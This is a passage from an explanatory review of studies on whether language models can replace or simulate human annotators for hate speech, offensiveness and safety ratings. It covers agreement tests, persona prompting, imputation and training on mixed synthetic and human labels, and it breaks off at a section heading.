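A question is difficult if few comments get an answer that indicates hate, as with the question about mass killing. Severity is how much it takes for a rater to call a comment hateful, so raters with high severity flag fewer comments. Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 2, a yes-or-no question has a difficulty of 1, and the threshold is 0. A rater with a severity of 0 has log-odds of 1 of saying yes, which is a 73% chance, while a rater with a severity of −1 has log-odds of 2, or 88%.

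The method can separate these quantities because raters share comments and questions. If one rater gives milder answers than everyone else to the same comments, whatever the question, the method attributes this to the rater's severity. If all raters give mild answers to one question, it attributes this to the question's difficulty.

Nine models answered the same questions, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the usual measure they did well. On 70 comments that more than 200 people had each rated, the models' average kappa with the median human answer ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, depending on the question. (This was a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement.) The Rasch analysis nevertheless found several systematic differences:

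- All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. GPT-5.4 came closest, with a severity of −0.18, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B had −0.76. Compared with a rater at 0, these figures multiply the odds of a more hateful answer by about 1.2 and 2.1.
- The models applied the general label "hate speech" more broadly than their overall severity would predict, but were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or mass killing. One comment told an immigrant, with swearing, to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did.
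- Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly less ready to flag comments. These were the four that scored lowest on a general index of capability.
- The group that a comment targeted also mattered. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

The last difference matters most in a sensitive domain. If a platform removed comments on the basis of these labels, it would tend to protect gay people less than Muslims from comments that human raters considered equally hateful. The human ratings that set the scale may themselves be biased, so the finding doesn't establish that the models are wrong. But replacing human raters with one of these models would change who gets protection, which the high kappas don't show.

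More capable models tended to be closer to people in severity, so part of the gap may shrink as models improve. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' answers alone, it ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a correlation of 0.92). A researcher who only wants to find the most hateful comments could therefore rely on these models more safely than one who wants to report what percentage of comments are hateful.

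### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures says how much agreement is enough. People disagree with one another too, so even a careful person would not match a majority label every time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with individual annotators to see which of them better represents the rest of the group. The test has six steps:

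1. At least three people label the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one annotator aside, here called Ana, and scores her label for each item by the share of the other annotators who chose the same label. The model's label gets a score in the same way. For numerical ratings, the score depends on the distance from the others' ratings.
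3. The researcher counts how often the model scores at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana scores at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share is significantly higher than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε (epsilon). The allowance reflects the fact that the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
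5. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for the number of tests, so that at most 5% of the model's wins should be false ones on average.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that Ana and the model tie on 65 of 100 items, Ana does better on 20 and the model does better on 15. Ties count for both, so Ana's share is 85% and the model's is 80%. The model wins significantly with the allowance of 0.2 for experts (p ≈ 0.007), but not with the allowance of 0.1 for crowdworkers (p ≈ 0.20).

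The result depends heavily on the allowance used. In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset with an allowance below 0.05, and nearly every model passed with one above 0.3. The suggested allowance is largest when the annotators are experts, because experts cost the most. A larger allowance makes sense for tedious, low-stakes tasks. In medicine or child protection, though, people often hire experts because mistakes are serious, which is a reason for a smaller allowance. Calderon and colleagues do say that the seriousness of mistakes should influence the choice, and that high-stakes fields can require the model to beat more than half of the annotators.

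The test has a deeper problem where people disagree for good reasons. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with categories, the ideal model always predicts the majority vote. It would therefore label the earlier invented comment "not offensive", as six of the ten raters did, even though most of the group it was about disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that in hate speech detection, often only a single annotator from an underrepresented group spots the offence, and they propose a version of the test that gives minority votes more weight.

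### Emotional support and skin images

Two of the ten datasets in the same study concern health. In the first, four experts assessed the emotional support that chatbots offered to queer young people. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each won against three of the four experts and passed overall, while the other four models failed. Results differed greatly between the ten qualities that the experts judged. All six models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four other qualities. The qualities on which models did poorly often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of the young person's situation.

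The second dataset contains images of skin lesions, which six trained annotators scored for five features that help to identify melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six annotators, GPT-4o mini against four and GPT-4o against none. All four models that could process images passed on colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A clinic that looked only at Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall result could easily miss this weakness.

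These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. Evaluators still need to test each quality separately, because a chatbot's reply can be sensitive in tone but leave out something a distressed teenager needs to know.

### Swapping a model into the panel

Another test replaces one person's labels with the model's and checks whether the panel still agrees as well as before. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works with more than two annotators and when some people skipped items. The model passes only if agreement is practically the same after the swap, so a model that raises it too much also fails.

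GPT-4o mini passed the equivalence test on film ratings but failed it on judging whether politicians' statements about COVID-19 were true. In the COVID-19 task, replacing one of the 43 human annotators with the model changed the panel's agreement (alpha) from 0.098 to 0.100, but the results varied too much to establish equivalence. The failure is hard to interpret because one annotator among 43 has little effect on alpha and the people barely agreed more than chance would predict. Even random labels only lowered alpha to 0.090.

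*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduces the latest of these tests. Earlier tests need the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in crowdwork. The new one repeatedly draws a random set of items, picks three human labels for each and replaces one with the model's label. A model passes if the researchers can be confident that the swap lowers agreement by less than a set margin, by default a tenth of the gap between the human alpha and 1. That margin is 0.01 when the human alpha is 0.9 and 0.08 when it is 0.2.

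Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). The task mattered more than the model or the prompt. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none did on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where Sachdeva and Boudol had found high kappas. Those kappas measured agreement with the median rating from more than 200 people on 70 comments, not how well a model fits into a panel of three people.

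There is also good evidence for substitution. In 49 of the 71 passes, the panel agreed more after the swap, which suggests that the model was a better choice than one more person from the same pool. Omar and colleagues checked the test's results on one image dataset with known correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

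Contested judgements have no agreed set of correct labels. Omar and colleagues simulated a panel of raters in which a larger and a smaller group held different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed the test. When the larger group dominated the panel, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even though it faithfully represented some of the raters.

The same problem appeared in real data from the smaller DICES set of chatbot-safety ratings. Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 passed when the researchers drew panels from all the raters. The researchers then ran the test separately within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma, much the smallest of the four models, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. These failures are not independent evidence, because all three models were compared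 with the same raters' answers, but testing only the whole pool would not have revealed them.

### What a pass does not license

Passing these tests isn't enough to justify replacing every annotator with a model, which is what projects that want to save money usually do. The tests compare the model with one annotator at a time, or replace one label in a panel. Several people's mistakes partly cancel out, but if one model labels the whole dataset, any leaning it has, such as flagging comments about gay people less readily, pushes labels in the same direction throughout. The tests don't measure how much this distorts a final count or affects a classifier trained on the labels.

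Whether a model passes also depends on the human annotators it is compared with. A model can beat careless annotators and still label poorly, and Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could choose weak annotators on purpose. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, even random labels began to pass once the alpha among human annotators fell below 0.1. They therefore advise against using their test when alpha is below 0.2. Alpha for the safety ratings in DICES is right at that limit, so passing there is weak evidence even for the pool as a whole. No test of this kind can detect a prejudice that the annotators and the model share, because it measures only agreement.

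A pass also applies only to the language, definition of harm and model version tested, so a team that changes any of these needs fresh human labels and a new test. For the emotional-support data, the team would also need a separate result for each quality. For hate speech, it would need one for each group that the comments target and each group of raters whose judgement matters. A single test often needs only 100 items, but if each of 14 target groups needs 100, people must label 1,400.

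Finally, a statistical test can't establish that replacing human raters is acceptable, because even if a model simulated them perfectly, who should have authority over the labels would still be an open question.

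## Experiments with simulated raters

Most of the comparisons so far treated the model as another annotator with no stated identity. Some researchers instead want the rating that a particular person, or the members of a particular group, would have given. They have three main ways to get it from a model.

| Method | What the model receives | What researchers usually check it against |
|---|---|---|
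| Persona prompting | A description of a person, such as "a Black woman aged 25 to 29" | The average or the spread of the group's real ratings |
| Fine-tuning on past ratings | Further training on texts with the ratings that known annotators gave them | The rating that one annotator gave to one text |
| Annotation imputation | The filled cells of a table of texts and annotators | Real ratings that the researchers hid beforehand |

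How accurate simulated raters appear depends on whether their ratings are compared with a group's average or with individual ratings. Suppose ten women rate a comment on a scale from 1 to 5, and five choose 1 and five choose 5. A model that answers 3 whenever it simulates a woman matches the group's average, but it gets all ten individual ratings wrong and doesn't show that the women disagree.

### Persona prompts and image safety

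DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation) is a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The raters gave nearly 32,000 responses to 1,000 images, scoring how harmful each image was on a five-point scale.

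The groups differed modestly. When rating how harmful an image was to them, Black raters were more likely than white raters to give the higher score, with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. For women compared with men, the probability was 0.55. Such differences can still change decisions. When the researchers simulated panels of five raters, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 images for bias that panels of everyone else passed.

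Rastogi and colleagues then had a small Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, rate the same images. One prompt gave only the task, and another also told the model to take the perspective of one of the 30 groups. They measured the match between the model's ratings and the people's with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on whether both order each pair of images the same way. Averaged over the groups, tau was 0.024 without demographics and 0.23 with them. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.23 means that the model ordered about 62 pairs in 100 the same way as the people, compared with 50 for guessing.

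This improvement may not be due to persona prompting, because the two prompts also differed in how they described the scale. Both asked for a score from 0 to 4, but only the demographic prompt explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe. Without that explanation, the model may have confused the two ends of the scale. Tau rose by a similar amount for every gender, age band and ethnicity (0.19 to 0.23), which fits this simpler explanation. A fair test would explain the scale in both prompts and check whether scores from the "Black woman" prompt match Black women's ratings better than scores from the "white man" prompt do.

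Rastogi and colleagues describe the model's ability to simulate these ratings as low overall. Adding examples of human ratings to the prompt left the average at 0.23.

### Which groups a persona helps

A larger experiment, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), kept the task wording constant and added only the persona. It compared 43,402 ratings from 971 people with those of 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The ratings covered the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of work emails and the intimacy of tweets.

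They compared the spread of answers, not just the average. For each text, they took the probability that the model gave to each of the five possible ratings and set it beside the ratings from the matching group. The earth mover's distance (EMD) between the two is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. The maximum is 4, when everything has to move from one end of the scale to the other, so the score is:

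similarity = 1 − EMD / 4

Four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment that criticised men who tell women what they may do with their bodies. Two men chose the second-lowest level and two the middle. Two women chose the lowest level, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same average, but the similarity between their ratings is only 0.75. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached a similarity of 0.91 with the men when told to answer as a man, but only 0.67 with the women when told to answer as a woman. The second score was lower because the model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which only half the women chose.

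Even without a persona in the prompt, most models matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and they matched college-educated annotators best. Leaving demographics out therefore doesn't produce a neutral rater.

Adding a persona brought base models, which have only learned to continue text, closer to every group of annotators on average. Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests as chatbots do, barely changed on average, but they came closer to white annotators and men and moved further from women, Asian annotators and Black annotators.

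Similarity to human annotators fell most on offensiveness ratings. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to moving all its probability another 0.3 of a step away from theirs on the five-point scale. For Black women, similarity fell by 0.087. Larger models matched people better overall, but a persona helped them no more than it helped small ones.

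Occhipinti and colleagues also checked whether each persona moved the average rating by as much as the real group differed from everyone else. These are their results for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | Real difference from the average annotator | Shift caused by the persona in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
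| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |

The Black persona exaggerated a real difference by about half, and the "woman" persona created a difference that barely existed among the annotators. The researchers conclude that a persona brings out the model's associations with a group, which can be stereotypes, and that instruction tuning may cause the problem.

A persona can also improve the match by correcting a general error in the model, without capturing anything about the group it represents. Models rated the emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58), so most personas improved the match by raising the ratings. The Asian persona did so too, even though Asian annotators had rated the emails slightly below the average.

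Each text had only about six human ratings, so a group's "spread" often came from one or two people. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated their group comparisons with two checks designed to rule out such effects. They did not test the largest commercial models, which may respond to personas differently.

### Ratings without a human benchmark

Some persona experiments never compare the model with people. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) started from the queries in DICES, the chatbot-safety dataset. One model sorted them into 14 kinds of harm, and another wrote extra queries for the rarer kinds. GPT-4o and two smaller models then rated how unsafe each query was "under the given demographic context", such as that of a young Asian woman with a college education.

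GPT-4o had the highest reliability (0.87) and the lowest "demographic sensitivity" (0.12). Naseem and colleagues present low sensitivity as a strength and conclude that this kind of evaluation can be scalable and demographically robust. But a model that ignored the demographic context would have zero sensitivity and could still be perfectly reliable. Low sensitivity is a flaw if demographic groups judge the queries differently, and only human ratings can show whether they do.

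The researchers left out human annotation to avoid raters' subjectivity and the unbalanced make-up of earlier panels, but personas are supposed to reproduce subjective differences between raters. The prompt is also ambiguous, since the demographic context could describe either the person asking the question or the person judging it. The experiment can show how consistently models respond to such prompts, but not whether the ratings represent anyone.

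### Fine-tuning on past ratings

If models know too little about how groups rate, training them on real ratings might help. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this with 147,648 ratings by 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the exact rating that a given person gave to a given text. The model received one of four inputs:

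- the text alone
- the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education
- the text and an arbitrary number that identified the annotator
- the text, the demographics and the number

The first test used new texts, but the annotators' other ratings were in the training data. Demographics improved the predictions slightly. The arbitrary number improved them much more, although it contains no information about the annotator's background. Once the model had the number, adding demographics made no substantial difference.

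The second test used annotators the model had not seen. Adding their demographics or numbers to the text gave at most a negligible improvement. If the model had learned how older women, for example, tend to rate emails, demographics should have helped it predict the ratings of older women it had not seen.

To find out what the model had learned from demographics, Orlikowski and colleagues separated annotators with a unique profile from those whose profile many others shared. The improvement came mainly from the unique profiles. If a dataset has only one Black man in his sixties with a college degree, that description identifies him as surely as an ID number does. The model seems to have learned how he rates rather than how Black men in their sixties rate. People with rare profiles may instead have had experiences that shape their ratings more strongly, but identification is the more likely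 explanation because ID numbers alone also worked well.

The problem may lie more with the demographics than with the model. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in ratings, so a model may have little to learn from them. Sap and colleagues similarly found that attitudes tracked ratings of racist posts more closely than race did. But in a 2023 experiment by Fleisig and colleagues, demographics improved predictions, while annotators' ID numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues used data only from annotators living in the United States, and their main results come from one small model, although a shorter test with Mistral 7B gave the same pattern.

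In these experiments, a model could learn a person's rating habits from a modest number of examples (about 35 per person in the offensiveness data), although even the best predictions were only moderately accurate. It couldn't reliably simulate a new rater from a demographic profile, so a team that wants the views of 20 more Black women can't get them by fine-tuning on the ratings of the Black women it already has.

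### Imputation and lost disagreement

The version of Llama that used identifying numbers was in effect an imputation method. Imputation is better grounded than persona prompting because it starts from the person's own ratings, but Lowmanstone and colleagues found in 2023 that it can still understate how much annotators disagree.

The reason is partly arithmetical. Suppose five annotators rate a comment 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. Another five annotators skipped the comment, and their past ratings don't help predict what they would have said. The prediction with the smallest expected error is then 3 for each of them. Filling in five 3s leaves the mean unchanged but halves the variance to 1. The ten annotators now appear to mostly agree, although the five who skipped the comment would probably have disagreed with each other as much as the first five did.

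More generally, if a method's best guesses explain a share R² of the variance in real ratings, the guesses have only that share of the variance:

variance of the predictions = R² × variance of the real ratings

If demographics explain 10% of the variance in ratings, even a perfect demographic model that gives its best guess for each person will produce only a tenth of the real variance. Researchers can restore some of the spread by drawing each missing rating at random from the range of plausible ones. This makes the group look more realistic but the individual predictions less accurate, so the choice depends on whether the dataset's users need individual annotators' ratings or the overall level of disagreement.

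Better information about individual raters reduces the narrowing of predicted ratings. When Orlikowski and colleagues compared the spread of predicted and real ratings on the more disputed texts, the model that used raters' identifying numbers came closest to the real spread. A classifier trained on predicted ratings may inherit any narrowing that remains.

### Flattening and misportrayal

In the 2025 version of their work on replacing human participants, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson distinguish two ways a model can misrepresent a group. Flattening means that simulated members of the group resemble one another more than real members do. Misportrayal means that the model portrays the group inaccurately, often reflecting what outsiders think of its members more than what the members themselves think. A simulation can do both at once, for example by having every simulated woman take offence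 at a comment that real women disagree about.

They attribute misportrayal to the training text. Most writing does not state its author's race or gender, so the words "a blind person" appear more often in text about blind people than in text that a blind person evidently wrote. When a prompt asks for a blind person's opinion, the model may therefore draw on what others have written. They attribute flattening to training that rewards a model for producing likely text, which favours a group's most typical answer over its less common ones.

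Instruction tuning appears to make flattening worse. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly models spread their probability over the five ratings, from 0 (all on one rating) to 1 (an even spread). Base models averaged 0.92 and instruction-tuned models 0.27. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite earlier work in which chatbot-style models, given a demographic profile, put most of their probability on a single answer.

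Using base models instead would not solve the problem. A wide spread can simply reflect a model's uncertainty about the answer. Without personas, the instruction-tuned models in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues also matched people better than the base models, by 0.077. Instruction tuning helps a model interpret the text, which improves its match with every group, but it does not help the model predict how the groups differ.

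### Pew's synthetic survey respondents

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a September report from the Pew Research Center, tested whether AI-generated answers can reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. The answers came from "digital twins", simulated respondents built from profile information. The synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, and their errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

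The errors resemble both flattening and misportrayal. According to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the same report, synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Occhipinti and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in ratings of offensiveness.

Surveys differ from annotation in ways that limit the comparison. A survey asks people about their own opinions and experiences, and the result is usually a percentage of the population. An annotator judges a particular comment or image, and much of the judgement depends on its content. Some annotation tasks may therefore be easier to simulate than a survey, because a model can read the comment but has no similar evidence when it guesses a stranger's opinion of the president. But a model may have seen widely reported polls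 on major issues in training, whereas nobody has published how Black women feel about most individual comments.

### The case for models as estimators

*From Fallback to Frontline* makes the strongest argument that models can do better than people. Its task is perspective-taking, which means estimating how a group would judge an item. The researchers ask a model what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, rather than telling it to answer as a woman. People who do this task also have to guess, because nobody can observe the views of all women directly.

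If several estimates are averaged, their expected squared error has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Bias is the error the estimates share on average. V is the variance of a single estimate around that average, γ (gamma) is the correlation between different estimators' errors, and k is the number of estimates. Averaging more estimates shrinks only the last part.

In an invented example, people's estimates are off by 10 percentage points on average (a squared bias of 0.01), with a variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.25 between people. One person's expected squared error is 0.05, and the average of ten people's estimates has an error of 0.023. A model that is off by 15 points on average, with a variance of only 0.001, has an error of 0.0235. The model is more biased than the people, but its answers vary so little that its error is lower than one person's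 and almost as low as that of the ten-person average.

The main experiment used 120 online comments. For each comment, about 55 women and 55 men said whether they themselves found it toxic, and their answers set the true percentages. The researchers also collected such answers from about 15 non-binary people per comment. Other people and a range of models then estimated the percentages without seeing those answers.

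The GPT models in the main comparison had lower errors than a single person for all three groups, even when the person belonged to the group being estimated. People tended to underestimate how many group members would find a comment toxic. They also did worse when estimating another group's views, especially when women estimated men's, while the models' accuracy changed little from group to group.

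For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as asking three to five women directly and taking the percentage who said yes. This is useful for projects with three annotators per item, but matching such a small sample doesn't require great accuracy. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, the proportion among four randomly chosen women has an expected squared error of 0.06. An estimate that is off by nearly 25 percentage points has about the same squared error.

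### Where the advantage ends

According to *From Fallback to Frontline*, a model is likely to be a better estimator than people when the group is too broad or varied for any one member to know all of it well, and when either the budget allows only a few human labels per item or the available people come from outside the group. People are likely to do better when the group is small and cohesive, or so uncommon that the model has learned little about it beyond stereotypes. Differences between models were also large enough to change whether the model or people did better.

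Tests on DICES support part of this account. Errors rose in all 16 models as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latina women. Errors also tended to be larger for less common racial groups. But several models did better on young men without a college education than on young people as a whole, so narrower groups were not always harder.

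A model can also have a low overall error without capturing how groups differ. If it can detect that a comment is vile, it can predict that about 90% of any group will call the comment toxic without any information about the group. The researchers therefore tested whether estimators could predict which comments two groups would judge differently, by correlating the estimated and actual differences between the groups across comments.

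In predicting where women and men would disagree, the best model reached a correlation of 0.34 and people estimating their own group reached 0.27, a difference that could be due to chance. For men and non-binary people, the human estimators reached 0.31, while several strong models fell below 0.08, and these differences between people and models were statistically significant. Even 0.31 is a weak correlation, so people weren't good at this either, but most models could barely predict where men and non-binary people would disagree.

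Asking models to reason before answering often made their estimates worse, so developers can't assume that reasoning helps. For example, 89% of non-binary annotators judged a comment calling men trash to be toxic, but Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated 42%. The researchers call this pattern "criterion drift", because the model stops predicting how people will react and starts assessing whether the comment meets a definition.

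### Do the results contradict each other?

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments set different tasks. Orlikowski and colleagues tried to predict individual ratings, and Occhipinti and colleagues compared whole distributions. *From Fallback to Frontline* estimates only a group's average, which is easier. A model that answers "50%" for a divided group can be exactly right about the average but useless for simulating its members.

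This explanation, which *From Fallback to Frontline* proposes, covers only part of the gap. The personas studied by Occhipinti and colleagues also moved average ratings by the wrong amount. Differences in the prompts and the standards of comparison may account for that. Asking for a percentage leads a model to describe a group, while a persona leads it to play a character. *From Fallback to Frontline* cites earlier evidence that models describe the spread of opinion better than they act it out. Occhipinti and colleagues also compared a model with a persona to the same model without one, so a persona could make the model worse by that standard even if the model still beat a human guess.

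None of these experiments asked the same models both kinds of question about the same texts, so it is unclear how much the prompt matters. For now, if a project needs a group's average reaction, the evidence better supports asking a model to estimate it than generating a panel of personas. A platform that wants to hide comments that at least half of the targeted group finds offensive could use such estimates if it checks them against ratings from members of each group. It can also use those ratings to correct the estimates statistically. A dataset meant to represent individual viewpoints needs ratings from real people, and imputation can at most fill gaps between them.

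The two sides agree that simulated raters are weak for uncommon groups, which are also hard to recruit. *From Fallback to Frontline* could recruit only 97 non-binary participants and had 3.5 human estimates per comment for this group, compared with about eight for women and men. Researchers may therefore be most tempted to simulate raters from some of the groups that models have the least information about.

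## Training experiments that mix synthetic and human labels

A team that doesn't trust a model to replace its raters may still train a classifier on synthetic labels and a smaller number of human ones. The classifier learns general patterns from the labels, so scattered labelling errors partly cancel out, but it also learns consistent errors, such as missing a particular slur. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a case where scattered errors partly cancelled out. Three models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias, and classifiers trained on the votes beat the individual models on several measures.

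### How labels pull on a classifier

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels. The ordinary loss counts every label equally, whatever its source. A weighted loss multiplies the errors on synthetic labels by a weight, w:

loss = (sum of errors on human labels + w × sum of errors on synthetic labels) / (number of human labels + w × number of synthetic labels)

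Suppose a team has 1,000 human labels and 9,000 synthetic ones, and a tenth of the comments in each set contain a coded slur. People call 80 of their 100 such comments offensive. The model mostly misses the slur and calls only 180 of its 900 offensive. If the classifier has no other way to tell these comments apart, the usual loss is lowest when it gives all of them the same probability of being offensive:

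probability = (80 + 180w) / (100 + 900w)

| Weight of a synthetic label (w) | Synthetic share of the total weight | Predicted probability of "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 26% |
| 1/9 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 75% |

When synthetic and human labels have equal weight, the classifier calls all these comments harmless, even though people called 80% of the ones they labelled offensive. It calls them offensive only when w, the weight of a synthetic label relative to a human one, is below 1/9.

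Down-weighting also reduces the influence of correct synthetic labels, because the same w applies to ordinary comments that the model labels correctly. With w close to 0, the team has in effect trained on 1,000 labels. Weights that vary by item can preserve some of the useful labels' influence. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) trains two classifiers together and weights each synthetic label by how confident their predictions for that item have been and how much those predictions have changed. Labels that are easy to learn get more weight than harder, noisier ones. In a sensitive domain, though, a label can be hard to learn because it is wrong or because it reflects an uncommon view, and this method can't distinguish the two.

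### Caps, training order and filters

A cap limits the share of synthetic labels in the training set. A cap of 50% would let the team keep 1,000 of its 9,000 synthetic labels. This gives the same balance as weighting each synthetic label by 1/9, but it leaves the other 8,000 comments out of training.

Experiments differ on how much synthetic data is safe to include in training. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) notes that successful uses of synthetic text in training language models typically kept it below 20% of the mixture. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) found that even 10% raised the error on test data. But *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) got its best results with 70–80% synthetic text.

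The usefulness of synthetic data probably depends on how much real data a project has. The patent study dealt with a shortage of real data. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found that synthetic and human examples were about equally useful for fine-tuning up to roughly 100 examples. Beyond that, more human data kept improving the results, while the benefit of synthetic data levelled off. All four studies used synthetic text, so their percentages don't transfer directly to synthetic labels on real comments.

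The team also controls the influence of synthetic labels through training order. It trains on synthetic labels first and human labels last, so that the human labels can correct what the classifier learned earlier. The synthetic labels' remaining influence depends on how long the second stage runs and how strongly it changes the classifier. In the example, 100 human labels cover the coded slur and could correct the error, but there would be no such correction for a slur that appears only in the synthetic set.

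The evidence on training order is also mixed. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) used artificial course reviews. Synthetic data alone recovered about 52% of the performance of a model trained on real data, while training on synthetic data and then on real data matched or slightly exceeded real data alone. In the patent study, however, simple shuffling worked better than a planned training order or filtering with a classifier.

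Filtering removes or replaces the synthetic labels that seem least reliable. In the course-review study, a language model scored how well each text supported its label, and its scores agreed moderately with human judgements (a kappa of 0.56). Such scoring can catch a label that has little to do with the text, but it is less likely to catch an error that both the labelling and checking models make, such as missing the same slur.

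### Adding ratings from missing groups

Most of these experiments assume one correct label per item. Xu, Derricks and colleagues instead tried to predict each annotator's rating, and tested whether synthetic ratings could fill gaps in the groups represented.

Their model is called DEM-MoE (Demographic-Aware Mixture of Experts). A mixture of experts is a neural network containing several smaller networks, the "experts", and a gate that selects which of them process each input. Here the input combines the text, a set of numbers learned for the individual annotator, and further sets for traits such as age and race. The gate scores the experts, selects those with the highest scores (two or three in most of the experiments), and blends their outputs into one predicted rating. Extra terms in the loss keep a few experts from processing all the inputs and encourage the experts to specialise. Annotators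 from similar groups can then share an expert without the model treating all annotators alike.

When trained only on human ratings, DEM-MoE had the lowest average error of six methods on a large set of toxicity ratings, for every demographic trait the researchers used to group the results. It also did well on ratings of offensiveness and of doctors' communication. A fine-tuned Llama model did better on DICES, where demographics predicted ratings only weakly. In four of the five datasets, 85% to 92% of the annotators appeared in both the training and test data, so these results mostly concern people whose ratings the model had already been trained on.

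The researchers then used persona prompts with Llama 3.3 70B to impute ratings. The imputed ratings were unreliable training data. Their average error was higher than that of always guessing the dataset's mean rating on politeness (0.93 against 0.85) and doctors' communication (1.02 against 0.87), though it was lower on the other three datasets.

Xu and colleagues tested four ways of adding synthetic ratings. Three used random personas and differed in how many ratings they added to each item: half as many as it had real ones, an equal number, or enough to bring every item to the same total. The fourth grouped annotators by demographics and rating habits, then drew half the personas from typical members of one group and half from very different groups to create disagreement.

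They combined each set with the human ratings in three ways: training on synthetic ratings first and human ones last, mixing both at equal weight, and mixing them with a separate weight for each synthetic rating. Human ratings always had a weight of 1. The weight of a synthetic rating was:

weight = (1 / error for the persona's demographic groups) × (1 / error for the persona's cluster) × (1 / cluster's share of annotators)

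A cluster is a set of people with similar combinations of traits, such as young Black women with a high-school education. The first two factors give more weight to personas whose ratings tend to match real people's, and the third gives more weight to rare perspectives. Weighting can therefore make a synthetic rating count more than a human one. If both errors are 1 point and the cluster contains 2% of annotators, the formula gives a weight of 50. Unless the researchers rescaled the weights, one synthetic rating would then count as much as 50 human ones, for a group about which they had little human data.

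| Ratings | Effect of adding synthetic ratings |
|---|---|
| Offensiveness of comments | Helped, mainly when mixed with human ratings, with or without weights |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | Helped in the same way |
| Politeness of emails | Little benefit, though weighted training with the curated personas had the lowest error |
| Doctors' communication | No benefit, and the curated personas did worst |

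Random personas helped more than the curated ones on offensiveness and safety, which makes it doubtful that the benefit came from representing missing groups. The model may just have learned more about the texts from the extra ratings. Comparing them with synthetic ratings made without personas could have tested this.

The study doesn't establish which groups gained or lost from the synthetic ratings, because it reports the blending results as averages across demographic categories. The imputed ratings were about as accurate for minority groups as for larger ones, with some exceptions. They were less accurate for annotators without a high-school diploma on politeness, and for those in the "Other" race category on doctors' communication. The average error could fall even if the error for either of these groups rose. Xu and colleagues advise using synthetic ratings sparingly for such personal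 judgements.

### Replacing the last tenth of the human data

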